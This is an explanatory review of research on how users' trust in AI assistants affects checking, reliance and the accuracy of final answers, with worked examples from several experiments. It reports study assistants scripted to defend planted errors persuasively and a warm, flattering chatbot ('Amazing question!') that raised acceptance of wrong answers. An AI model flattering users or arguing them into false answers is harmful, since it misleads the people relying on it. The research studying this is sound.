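# User trust in AI assistants and the quality of results: reliance, skepticism and task outcomes

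## What do trust, reliance and quality mean here, and how are they measured?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are conversational programs that answer questions and draft text. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and some of their fluent answers are false. Users must decide whether to accept, check or discard each answer. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how trust affects that decision and how the decision affects the quality of the finished work.

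In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) put six factual questions to 199 people. One was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants saw four options, a chatbot's answer with links to sources, and a button that opened a web search. Some saw the correct answer, Colombia, while others saw Venezuela, written in the same style and with links that worked just as well. A correct final answer earned a bonus of ten pence. Someone who saw "Venezuela" and knew little about South American plants could select it and move on after ten seconds, or open the search results and read.

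Trust is an attitude, in this case that person's expectation that the chatbot will give good answers. Reliance is a behaviour, such as selecting Venezuela because the chatbot proposed it. Verification is checking an output against another source, or by one's own work, before accepting it, as the person does by opening the search results first. Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. A user may trust an assistant and still check an answer on which a lot depends. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a user may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway. Skepticism is a general disposition to doubt the assistant, whatever the answer.

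The literature uses these terms loosely. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on programming assistants often uses "trust" to mean only the likelihood that a programmer accepts the generated code. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) uses "overtrust" to mean accepting a wrong recommendation, which is a behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) suspect that studies disagree on whether transparency increases trust in AI partly because some measured an attitude and others a behaviour.

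"Quality" also covers two things. Assistant accuracy is the share of the assistant's outputs that are right. Final accuracy is the share of answers that are right after the user has accepted, changed or rejected those outputs. Yazan and colleagues fixed assistant accuracy at 50%, giving each participant three right and three wrong answers, and observed final accuracy. The two are linked by how the user handles each output, and there are four possibilities.

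| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Measured as rates, over-reliance is the share of *wrong* outputs that the user accepts, under-reliance is the share of *right* outputs that the user rejects, and appropriate reliance is the share of *all* outputs that the user either accepts when right or rejects when wrong. Someone who accepts everything therefore has an over-reliance rate of 100%, an under-reliance rate of zero, and an appropriate-reliance rate equal to the assistant's accuracy.

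An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, shows why it is useful to fill in all four cells. Their 162 participants judged whether details that an AI tool had extracted from popular science articles were correct; by design, 30% on average were not. One group, which could check the full article, accepted 71.5% of the answers and judged 85.7% correctly. If exactly 30 answers in every 100 were wrong, this group accepted about 64 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and rejected 6 right and 22 wrong. It therefore accepted about 26% of the wrong answers (over-reliance) and rejected about 9% of the right ones (under-reliance). A second group, which had a language model's explanation of each answer instead of the article, accepted 86.5% and judged 80.8% correctly. The same arithmetic puts its over-reliance near 60% and its under-reliance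 near 2%. Final accuracy differed by five points, and the differences among the study's groups were not statistically significant, but the second group's over-reliance was more than double the first's.

Irons and colleagues also used a simpler measure. Since 70% of the answers were right, users should accept about 70% of them. An acceptance rate far from 70% is a useful warning sign, but a rate near 70% is weak evidence of good judgment. A person who accepted 70% of the answers at random would meet this target but judge only 58% of the answers correctly. Accepting the right 70% depends on both the user's discrimination (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) and their acceptance threshold (how convincing an answer must seem before they accept it).

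In that task, rejecting a wrong answer was enough, but often people must also find the right one. A participant who rejects Venezuela may then pick another wrong country from the list, which counts as appropriate reliance even though the final answer is wrong. When a question has only one right answer, final accuracy can equal the rate of appropriate reliance but never exceed it.

### Origins in research on automation

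These distinctions predate chatbots and come from work on autopilots, alarms and process control. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation* gave the two failures their standard names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, which includes failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would do the job well, for example by switching it off. Over-reliance and under-reliance are the same two failures, applied to individual outputs rather than to the machine as a whole.

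In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in psychological terms, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They were less concerned with raising trust than with matching it to what the system can do, which they called calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it can lead to disuse. Lee and See recognised that workload and time pressure also affect whether an operator relies on a machine, so a person's reliance may not match their trust. Much of the later research examines how far the two differ.

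The term automation bias comes from the same tradition. It means the tendency to favour an automated aid's suggestions and disregard contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. This leads to errors of commission, in which the user follows a wrong suggestion, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a word that was right. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling that the spell-checker did not underline.

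Errors of commission fall in the over-reliance cell of the table. Errors of omission don't fit there well, because there is no explicit output to accept. A lawyer who asks an assistant to list the risky clauses in a contract, and never reads the clauses missing from the list, treats those clauses as safe although the assistant never said they were. Experiments that present one answer at a time cannot detect this kind of error, but people who use an assistant to summarise or review documents can clearly make it.

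### The instruments

Most trust questionnaires in the field derive from one that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements, including "The system is dependable", "I can trust the system" and "I am wary of the system", on a seven-point scale. Researchers shorten and reword it freely. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study in which gig drivers tried out a scheduling tool, changed "I can trust the system" to a statement about trusting the schedules that the tool recommended. Irons and colleagues used a recent three-item version about whether respondents could trust the AI tool, were confident in it and found it reliable.

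Rewording a trust question matters because it changes what respondents have in mind when they answer, and a trust score means little without knowing what that was. Irons and colleagues gave their three items twice, once about the AI that produced the answers and once about the supporting material. Trust in the AI correlated with acceptance (r = .57) and accounted for about a third of its variation, while trust in the supporting material hardly correlated with it (r = .06).

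Reliance is measured by what people do, most simply by how often they agree with the AI. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that a match may not reflect reliance, because the user might have given the same answer alone. To separate the two cases, researchers have participants answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that they reviewed.

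A first answer makes it possible to count switches. Suppose that a user answers 20 questions, disagrees with the assistant at first on five, and then adopts its answer on two of those five. The agreement fraction is 17 out of 20, or 85%, which looks like heavy reliance. The switch fraction, as He and colleagues use it, is two out of five, or 40%, which does not. (Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions, which would make it 10%, so the denominator is worth looking up before one compares two papers.)

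Neither figure shows whether the user was right to switch, so many recent studies use two ratios that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, among those where the user began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user kept the right answer, among those where the user began right and the advice was wrong. These ratios isolate the effect of the advice, but they leave out every case in which the user and the assistant agreed from the start. For example, a user who wrongly believes that the answer is Venezuela before seeing the chatbot confirm it counts as over-reliant in the two-by-two table but is left out of the ratios, even though this error lowers final accuracy as much as any other.

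The procedure is also partly artificial, because hardly anyone writes down an answer before asking ChatGPT. Having to commit to an answer first may itself make people think harder. Spillner and colleagues point out that earlier studies differ in whether participants answer first or see the advice immediately.

For numerical judgements there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

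Suppose a user guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, the assistant says 600 km, and the user settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 0.25, meaning the user moved a quarter of the way toward the assistant's answer. Zero means the user ignored the advice, and one means the user adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first guess and the advice are the same, and it also doesn't measure quality. If the true distance is 580 km, the move cuts the user's error from 180 km to 130 km. If it is 420 km, the same move raises the error from 20 km to 30 km.

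None of these measures shows whether anyone checked the AI's answers. Some earlier studies asked participants only whether they had used another source. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that logged the address of every page they opened during the task, and then sorted the addresses into AI sources and other websites. This is clearly better than relying on memory, but the extension recorded only which tab was active, so the log can't show whether someone studied a page or glanced at it. Participants could also delete addresses from the record.

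*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) logged the clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting and window switches of 77 participants as they worked on three tasks, including an article summary and a travel plan, with an assistant whose output contained plausible falsehoods planted by the researchers. The study measured over-reliance as the extent to which those falsehoods appeared in the finished work. This measure is usable for open-ended tasks, where a user may take half a paragraph and rewrite the rest, so there is no single moment of acceptance. Frequent copying and pasting went with high over-reliance, and careful reading of the task at the start went with low over-reliance.

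Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported final accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. There is therefore more evidence about people relying on AI too much than too little.

### When to ask about trust

Questionnaires usually come at the end of an experiment, when participants have used the assistant and know what they are rating. By then they have also formed a view of how well things went, and may have caught the assistant in errors. The correlation of .57 in the study by Irons and colleagues comes from such a questionnaire. It is possible that trusting participants accepted more answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants who had accepted many answers may have inferred that the AI must be accurate, and so reported more trust. They add that the influence may run in both directions. A single correlation cannot distinguish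 between these explanations.

The difficulty is greater in the experiment with the Colombia question. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as a stable tendency that participants brought to the experiment, but participants filled in the trust scale after six questions, three of which the chatbot had answered wrongly. People who searched the web and found that Venezuela was the wrong answer had good reason to rate the chatbot lower, while people who never checked had no such reason. That alone would link low trust to frequent checking, even if trust didn't influence anyone's decision to check.

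The natural remedy is to ask about trust before the behaviour it is meant to explain. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured general attitudes to AI before the task and asked about the advisor's trustworthiness afterwards. The task could not have influenced those earlier answers, but a general attitude to AI is not the same as trust in the particular assistant being used. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had users rate their trust between problems and related each rating to whether they accepted the AI's recommendation on the next problem. The later decision cannot have caused the earlier rating, but the user's past experience with the assistant, or a habit of accepting recommendations, may have influenced both.

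Asking people about trust before a task could change how they behave during it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, in which answering questions about a behaviour or attitude changes what people do next. For example, someone who has just rated whether an AI is dependable might start to watch it more closely.

Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether answering a trust questionnaire changes how people behave towards an AI. Their 149 participants judged patterns in Kandinsky Figures, abstract pictures made up of simple geometric shapes, with recommendations from an AI whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. Participants were split into four groups, which filled in either a short or a long questionnaire, either before the first block of trials or before the second. If the questions altered behaviour, people who had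 already answered them should have treated the AI differently in the first block from people who had not. The researchers found no effect of the questionnaire on how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took.

That is reassuring, within limits. With about 75 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment was likely to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation but unlikely to detect a much smaller one. It is still the best available sign that studies can ask about trust before the task without distorting the result.

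In the same experiment, correlations between trust and dependence on the AI were "notably low", in the researchers' words. Participants' dependence instead matched the level of reliability that the researchers had told them the AI had. Irons and colleagues found a correlation of .57, but they asked about trust after the task, whereas Schrills and colleagues asked before a block of trials. Much of the usual correlation may therefore come from people adjusting their trust to fit how they have already behaved, though the tasks and scales differ too much for this to be more than a suspicion.

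## Do people who trust an assistant more check it less?

People who trust an assistant more check it less on average. In the experiment with the Colombia question, participants who reported more trust in chatbots opened other websites less often and accepted more of the chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones. Surveys of students and office workers found a similar pattern. The link is weak, though, because many people check everything or nothing, whatever answer they see, and some accept answers that they doubt.

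### Who opened another page

After seeing the chatbot's answer and before choosing their own, participants in that experiment could send the chatbot a follow-up message, open another AI source (a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary), or open an ordinary website. A follow-up message doesn't count as verification here because it goes back to the chatbot that gave the answer.

Yazan and colleagues found that most people had a fixed habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for only some questions. Those who looked elsewhere nearly always ran their own search, and only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

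To see how people who checked differed from those who didn't, the researchers estimated how several characteristics changed the log-odds of each action. A positive number in the table means the action became more likely, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant estimate. The first three rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, which for trust was just over one point on a seven-point scale. Chatbot literacy means familiarity with terms such as "token" and "hallucination".

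| | Messaged the chatbot | Opened another AI source | Opened an ordinary website |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | +0.99* | −1.18* | −2.72* |
| Question seemed harder for the chatbot | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.41* |
| Greater chatbot literacy | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.58 |
| Warm rather than neutral chatbot | −0.72 | +0.24 | −0.59 |
| Chatbot's answer was right | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.02 |

More trusting participants went to ordinary websites much less and to other AI sources somewhat less, but they were more likely to ask the chatbot itself a question. The coefficient of −2.72 for ordinary websites looks large because it compares people with the same personal inclination to check, and that inclination varied widely. By a standard approximation, someone with average trust opened an ordinary website for about 55% of the questions, compared with about 36% for someone one standard deviation more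 trusting and about 73% for someone one standard deviation less trusting.

There was no detectable difference between how often participants checked the chatbot's right answers and how often they checked its wrong ones. The two looked alike, so participants had little basis for deciding which to check. People who always checked therefore spent as much effort on right answers as on wrong ones, while people who never checked could catch errors only by using what they already knew.

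Yazan and colleagues call this trust "prior", although participants rated it only after the task. Two details suggest that the errors participants caught during the task don't fully explain the link between trust and checking. Trust correlated with how often people used chatbots in daily life (r = .33), which answering six questions could not have changed. And the 82 participants who checked everything started with the first question, before they had caught any errors, although the errors they then found may have contributed to their low trust.

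People's descriptions of their checking matched the log poorly. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust an answer, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people opened ordinary websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 opened them either for every question or for none. Some of these people may have varied their use of AI sources instead, or been suspicious on all six questions.

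The sample was also unusual. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to the browser extension. Those who stayed may be more relaxed about technology than most people, or more cooperative.

### Trust, warmth and wrong answers

An extra standard deviation of trust also roughly doubled the odds that a given participant would accept a wrong answer, and it raised the odds of accepting a right one by about 70%. One would expect this pattern if trusting people have a lower threshold for accepting answers, whether right or wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason likewise found in *Adjust for Trust* that trust at the start of an interaction correlates with reliance.

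Acceptance was even more strongly associated with how hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot. Those who thought it was hard were much less likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so someone who had just seen a website contradict the chatbot may have rated the question as hard for that reason.

Researchers assigned warmth at random, which makes the evidence on it better in one respect. The warm chatbot gave the same information as the neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. This style had no detectable effect on checking but roughly doubled the odds that a participant would accept a wrong answer (p = .03).

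Yazan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's warmth matters late in the process, when participants have found conflicting sources and have to pick one. A friendly tone may then make them more likely to side with the chatbot without noticing its influence. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

The estimated effect of warmth was 0.72 when the chatbot was wrong and 0.66 when it was right, so the results don't really support the researchers' further conclusion that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong. The effect for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = .057), but estimates this close give no reason to think the effects differ. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more inclined to agree, whatever the answer. Even that needs replication, since the effect across all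 six answers was not significant (p = .077).

### Why web searches did not help

Participants who opened other AI sources to check the assistant's answers gave more correct final answers, but those who opened ordinary websites did not.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first information one sees, explains the result for the websites. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first. Many said they looked for agreement between sources, so a single page that agreed with the chatbot could end the search. Such a page was easy to find because the researchers had made each wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries, for example, listed Venezuela as more biodiverse than Colombia. A participant could therefore check "Venezuela", find support for it and submit the wrong answer.

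This is an interpretation, since the extension did not record what people read. People may also have searched most on the questions they found hardest, which would make searching look less helpful than it was.

Yazan and colleagues point out that a chatbot can search several websites and combine the results, and they recommend consulting a second AI tool to verify answers. However, their own analysis found that a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI sources than usual, even though people who generally opened more AI sources were more accurate than people who opened fewer. Those people may have been more accurate because they were more careful or more skilled, rather than because they consulted several AI tools.

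The recommendation also lacks support when the first answer is wrong, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. In those cases, opening other AI sources had no significant association with accuracy (p = .33). The association was significant only when the chatbot was right (p = .02), perhaps because a second AI source reassured people who might otherwise have rejected a good answer.

### What people report about their own thinking

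Surveys can cover more ordinary work than six trivia questions. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of tasks the workers had done with AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more.

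People who are confident in the AI may see no need to check its work, while people who are confident in their own skills may be better able to check it. An accountant reading an AI-written tax note can see that a rule is out of date, but a novice who doubted the note would not know where to look.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely (a standardised coefficient of 0.64), and those who used it more reported less reflection (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand what they were studying (−0.21). In the researchers' model, trust affects thinking through use, so a student one standard deviation higher in trust would report about a quarter of a standard deviation less critical thinking (0.64 × −0.41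 ≈ −0.26). Some of the paper's confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates, so the exact values may not be reliable.

The students described their general habits in coursework, such as whether they question evidence, but not whether they had checked particular AI answers. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because students who dislike effortful thinking may turn to AI more often and come to trust it. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, not causes. They also raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens the habits students need to keep their use in check, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether this happens.

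Neither academic seniority nor experience with AI made a detectable difference to these relationships. Students who were more confident in their computer skills used AI more and, through that use, reported less reflection and critical thinking. This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' finding about self-confidence, but their survey asked workers how confident they were in doing the task. The students rated their confidence with technology, and a person can be comfortable using a chatbot without being able to tell whether its answer is right.

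Self-reports can cover months of real work, far longer than a laboratory session, and can show that people who trust AI also feel they think less when they use it. But they don't measure how many wrong answers people accept. Trusting workers may glance over a result without counting that as critical thinking, and skeptical workers may remember being more careful than they were. Records of real conversations don't settle the question either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they include what users say next but little of what users believe or later decide.

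### Where people look

Eye tracking comes closer to recording checks as they happen. In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) had 18 people mix coloured water on a laboratory rig while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which add text and graphics to the wearer's view. An AI assistant guided them through three tasks. In the first, it gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps, and a correct manual was visible next to the chat window throughout. People who trusted the AI more spent less time looking at the manual (rank correlation −.33) and more time looking at the chat (.29).

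This is only suggestive evidence that trust reduces checking. The ordinary correlation between trust and time on the manual was weaker (−.24) and not significant. The reported p-values appear to treat three tasks by each of 18 people as 54 independent observations, which makes a chance pattern look more reliable than it is. In the thesis's other study, where the assistant was accurate, Rejc found no link between trust and gaze.

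Time spent looking at the manual was unrelated to how many of the wrong instructions people followed. Rejc's definition of over-reliance included cases in which someone compared an instruction with the manual and followed the wrong instruction anyway.

Trust correlated with following wrong instructions (.59), but participants gave those ratings after the task. Rejc had also measured trust beforehand. At that point, the 11 people who went on to follow at least one wrong instruction had an average trust of 3.14 on a five-point scale, and the 7 who followed none averaged 2.98. After the task, the averages were 2.92 and 2.17. Most of the gap opened during the task, which suggests that lower trust was more a result of avoiding the errors than a cause. With so few participants, the difference between the two groups' changes in trust was not statistically significant (p = .13).

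People may also trust a headset differently from a chatbot. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally skeptical of what language models such as ChatGPT produce, but they expressed no such doubt about the instructions the headset displayed over their physical task. People's stated skepticism of AI in general may not extend to the guidance they are following at the time.

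### Accepting an answer without trusting it

People also accept answers for reasons that have little to do with trust. Liu and colleagues, who planted falsehoods in an assistant's output, discuss several. A person may be in a hurry, as their participants probably were with 15 minutes for each task. Someone with little interest in the task may accept any answer that completes it, and someone who knows too little about the subject to judge an answer may accept it because it is fluent. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much each reason contributed. Their instructions may also have made participants more likely to accept false answers, because they told participants to complete the tasks with the assistant.

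In the logs from one of those tasks, some participants appear to have accepted the assistant's answers despite doubting them. Participants ranked 15 items by importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the assistant offered a wrong ranking with plausible reasons. Nine people with high over-reliance paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had instructed the assistant to defend its errors convincingly. One participant reported explaining their disagreement to it, "and it convinced me".

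Liu and colleagues interpret this as noticing a possible error without acting on it, since these users did not consult another source. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine people doing one task, and the researchers inferred the doubt from pauses, questions and later comments. But the trusting participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly, messaging the chatbot more and opening other sources less. When an answer is wrong, asking the assistant to justify it may feel like checking but may only produce a more persuasive version of the same mistake.

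Experiments can understate how often people hastily accept an assistant's answers, because researchers often exclude participants who do this. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with all six answers and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had made no meaningful effort. This is a sensible way to protect the data, but some people also put little effort into using chatbots outside experiments.

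A user can also trust an assistant and still check it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, what it would cost and how much effort the check takes. Suppose a user believes that an assistant is right 95% of the time and that a check would catch any error. If a mistake would cost £1,000, the check is worth £50 (5% of £1,000), which may justify half an hour of reading. If a mistake would cost ten pence, the check is worth half a penny. Even a user who thinks the assistant is right half the time would gain only five pence from checking the ten-pence answer.

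Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues earned 10 pence for each correct answer. They were paid £12.50 an hour, so two minutes of their time was worth about 42 pence, and few checks could have earned back the value of the time they took. Yet 82 people looked up every question, which suggests they acted out of habit, conscientiousness or curiosity more than a weighing of costs.

Higher stakes should give even a trusting user a reason to check, but they might also discourage checking. Liu and colleagues suggest that people in medicine, law or finance might defer to an AI to avoid blame if something goes wrong. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show how carefully a trusting user would check when the stakes are high.

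## Do skeptical users get better results?

Wrong answers mislead skeptical users less often, but skeptical users are not always more accurate overall. In two of the three main studies, people who trusted AI less or viewed it less favourably got better results. In the third, they did better on questions where the AI gave wrong advice, but had no clear advantage overall. The assistant in each study was wrong about half the time, which favours skeptics, so it is unclear whether they would still do better with an assistant that is usually right.

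### Catching errors and rejecting right answers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim about it, for example that the company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes. Participants marked the claim as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the claims themselves and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models make with such tables.

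Each participant saw ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. A participant who accepted all seven figures would have scored 43%, and one who rejected them all, 57%. Average accuracy was about 67%.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation in general. The half with the less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. The link between attitude and accuracy held after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

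This pattern may reflect a greater reluctance to accept any figure more than a better ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. Suppose a participant checks 700 figures, 400 of them wrong, and rejects an extra 10% of both the right and the wrong ones. The participant would catch 40 more errors and reject 30 more right figures, so accuracy would rise slightly without any improvement in telling them apart.

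Doubt also did little to help people who lacked the knowledge to judge a figure. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions count. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

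Seeing errors early did not make people more careful. Half the participants saw three wrong figures first and the other half saw three correct ones, but both groups handled the remaining seven about equally well. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may arrive with firm beliefs about AI, or may judge each figure separately. Many participants may also have missed the early errors.

### Students who accepted almost everything

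In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave 432 University of Florida students 14 short pieces of Python code and asked what each would output. A chatbot recommended an answer to every problem and explained its reasoning. The researchers had planted errors of logic or syntax in six of the recommendations. Students could ask the chatbot follow-up questions before answering.

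The students accepted 86% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2.4% of the right ones. Their appropriate reliance averaged 61.8%. A student who accepted everything would have scored 57.1% (8 out of 14), so any checking the students did raised their average by less than five percentage points.

After the task, students rated their trust in the chatbot on a seven-point scale. Students who trusted it more tended to show less appropriate reliance (r = −.42) and lower final accuracy (r = −.38). Each additional point of trust was associated with a drop of 3.7 percentage points in appropriate reliance, or about half a problem out of 14.

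Appropriate reliance fell steeply between low and moderate trust, then levelled off. If the researchers measured trust relative to its average, as their description of the curve implies, their equation predicts appropriate reliance of about 70% for a student with a trust score of 3, 61% for a score of 5 and 57% for a score of 7. A student who accepted every recommendation would get almost exactly 57%. The curve therefore probably flattens because the most trusting students were already accepting nearly every recommendation, so more trust could hardly lower their appropriate reliance.

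Pitts and colleagues considered whether moderate trust might work best, since too little trust can lead people to reject good advice. They found no such optimum, but their students rejected so few correct recommendations that more trust could hardly have helped.

The low rate of under-reliance should be interpreted with care, because the researchers counted any answer that matched the chatbot's recommendation as acceptance. A student who ignored the chatbot and worked out every output correctly would be recorded as accepting all eight right recommendations and rejecting all six wrong ones. In this task, distrusting the assistant did not worsen the results of people who could do the work themselves.

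### Low trust without an overall advantage

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

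Participants with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

Study 1 compared 121 people who worked without AI with 238 who had the chat available. People without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with the chat answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. They never opened the chat for almost half of the questions, which are included in these scores. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice.

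Access to the chat also made people more confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, almost 12 points above the 65.3% average for people without AI. Their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about five points higher. Participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not detectably less confident.

Participants rated their trust in AI after answering the questions. Once they had opened the chat, participants who were one standard deviation more trusting had about three and a half times the odds of following wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, they had about a third of the odds of answering correctly. Across all three experiments, trusting participants' accuracy depended more on the quality of the advice than skeptical participants' accuracy did.

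Trusting participants did not necessarily do worse overall, because right advice could make up for the harm from wrong advice. Shaw and Nave did not test this directly, but they compared people who opened the chat at most once with people who opened it more often. In Study 2, the people who rarely opened it scored about a point lower on trust. The table shows the percentage of questions each group answered correctly. The last column is a simple average, since right and wrong advice were equally likely.

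| | Rarely opened the chat | Opened it more often, right advice | Opened it more often, wrong advice | Opened it more often, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 2:** no time limit | 51.5 | 80.0 | 20.4 | 50.2 |
| **Study 2:** 30 seconds per question | 34.0 | 71.3 | 12.1 | 41.7 |
| **Study 3:** no reward or feedback | 44.7 | 77.2 | 26.8 | 52.0 |
| **Study 3:** reward and feedback | 64.6 | 84.8 | 40.6 | 62.7 |

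People who rarely opened the chat avoided the damage from wrong advice but missed the benefit of right advice. Even with an assistant that was right only half the time, they were at best one or two points ahead of the others, and twice they were more than seven points behind. People chose how often to open the chat, and those who found the questions hard may have opened it more, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skepticism.

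### Does careful thinking protect people?

Shaw and Nave also measured participants' need for cognition (how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking) and gave them a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Across the three experiments, people who scored higher on either measure were less affected by whether the advice was right or wrong.

In Study 1, need for cognition seems to have helped mainly because people who scored higher on it opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they were not detectably less likely to follow its advice. People with higher fluid intelligence were less likely to follow wrong advice, even after asking the chat for advice. Neither trait predicted whether people followed the advice in Study 2, but in the pooled data both were associated with more resistance to wrong advice.

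Among the programming students, appropriate reliance had almost no correlation with need for cognition (.04) or with AI literacy, the students' own rating of how well they understood AI systems and their limits (.03). One possible reason for the difference is that the chatbot's recommendation appeared beside every problem, so a student who preferred to think alone could not leave it unopened.

Pitts and colleagues did find an interaction. The link between trust and poor reliance was stronger, rather than weaker, among students who scored high on AI literacy or on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking. In their model, when trust was low, students one standard deviation above the average in AI literacy were about four points better at relying appropriately than students one standard deviation below it, but this difference vanished when trust was high. The pattern for need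 for cognition was similar, with a difference of about three points at low trust.

The researchers suggest that once students trust the system, even reflective ones may stop checking it. There are at least two other explanations. Students who accepted everything scored 57% regardless of how much they knew about AI, which would shrink any difference that knowledge made among the most trusting. Students also rated their trust after the task, so knowledgeable ones may have given lower ratings because they had caught the chatbot's errors.

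The interactions may be due to chance. Pitts and colleagues tested four traits and found two significant results, with p-values of .014 and .040. Neither would remain significant under a common correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below .0125.

### Is "cognitive surrender" different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, outside the brain, whose answers can replace both. They distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. In their view, surrender can be rational because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

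They also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They describe automation bias as specific errors, and surrender as a broader disposition to depend on the AI, in which the user stops deliberating altogether. But accounts of automation bias already include something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of this.

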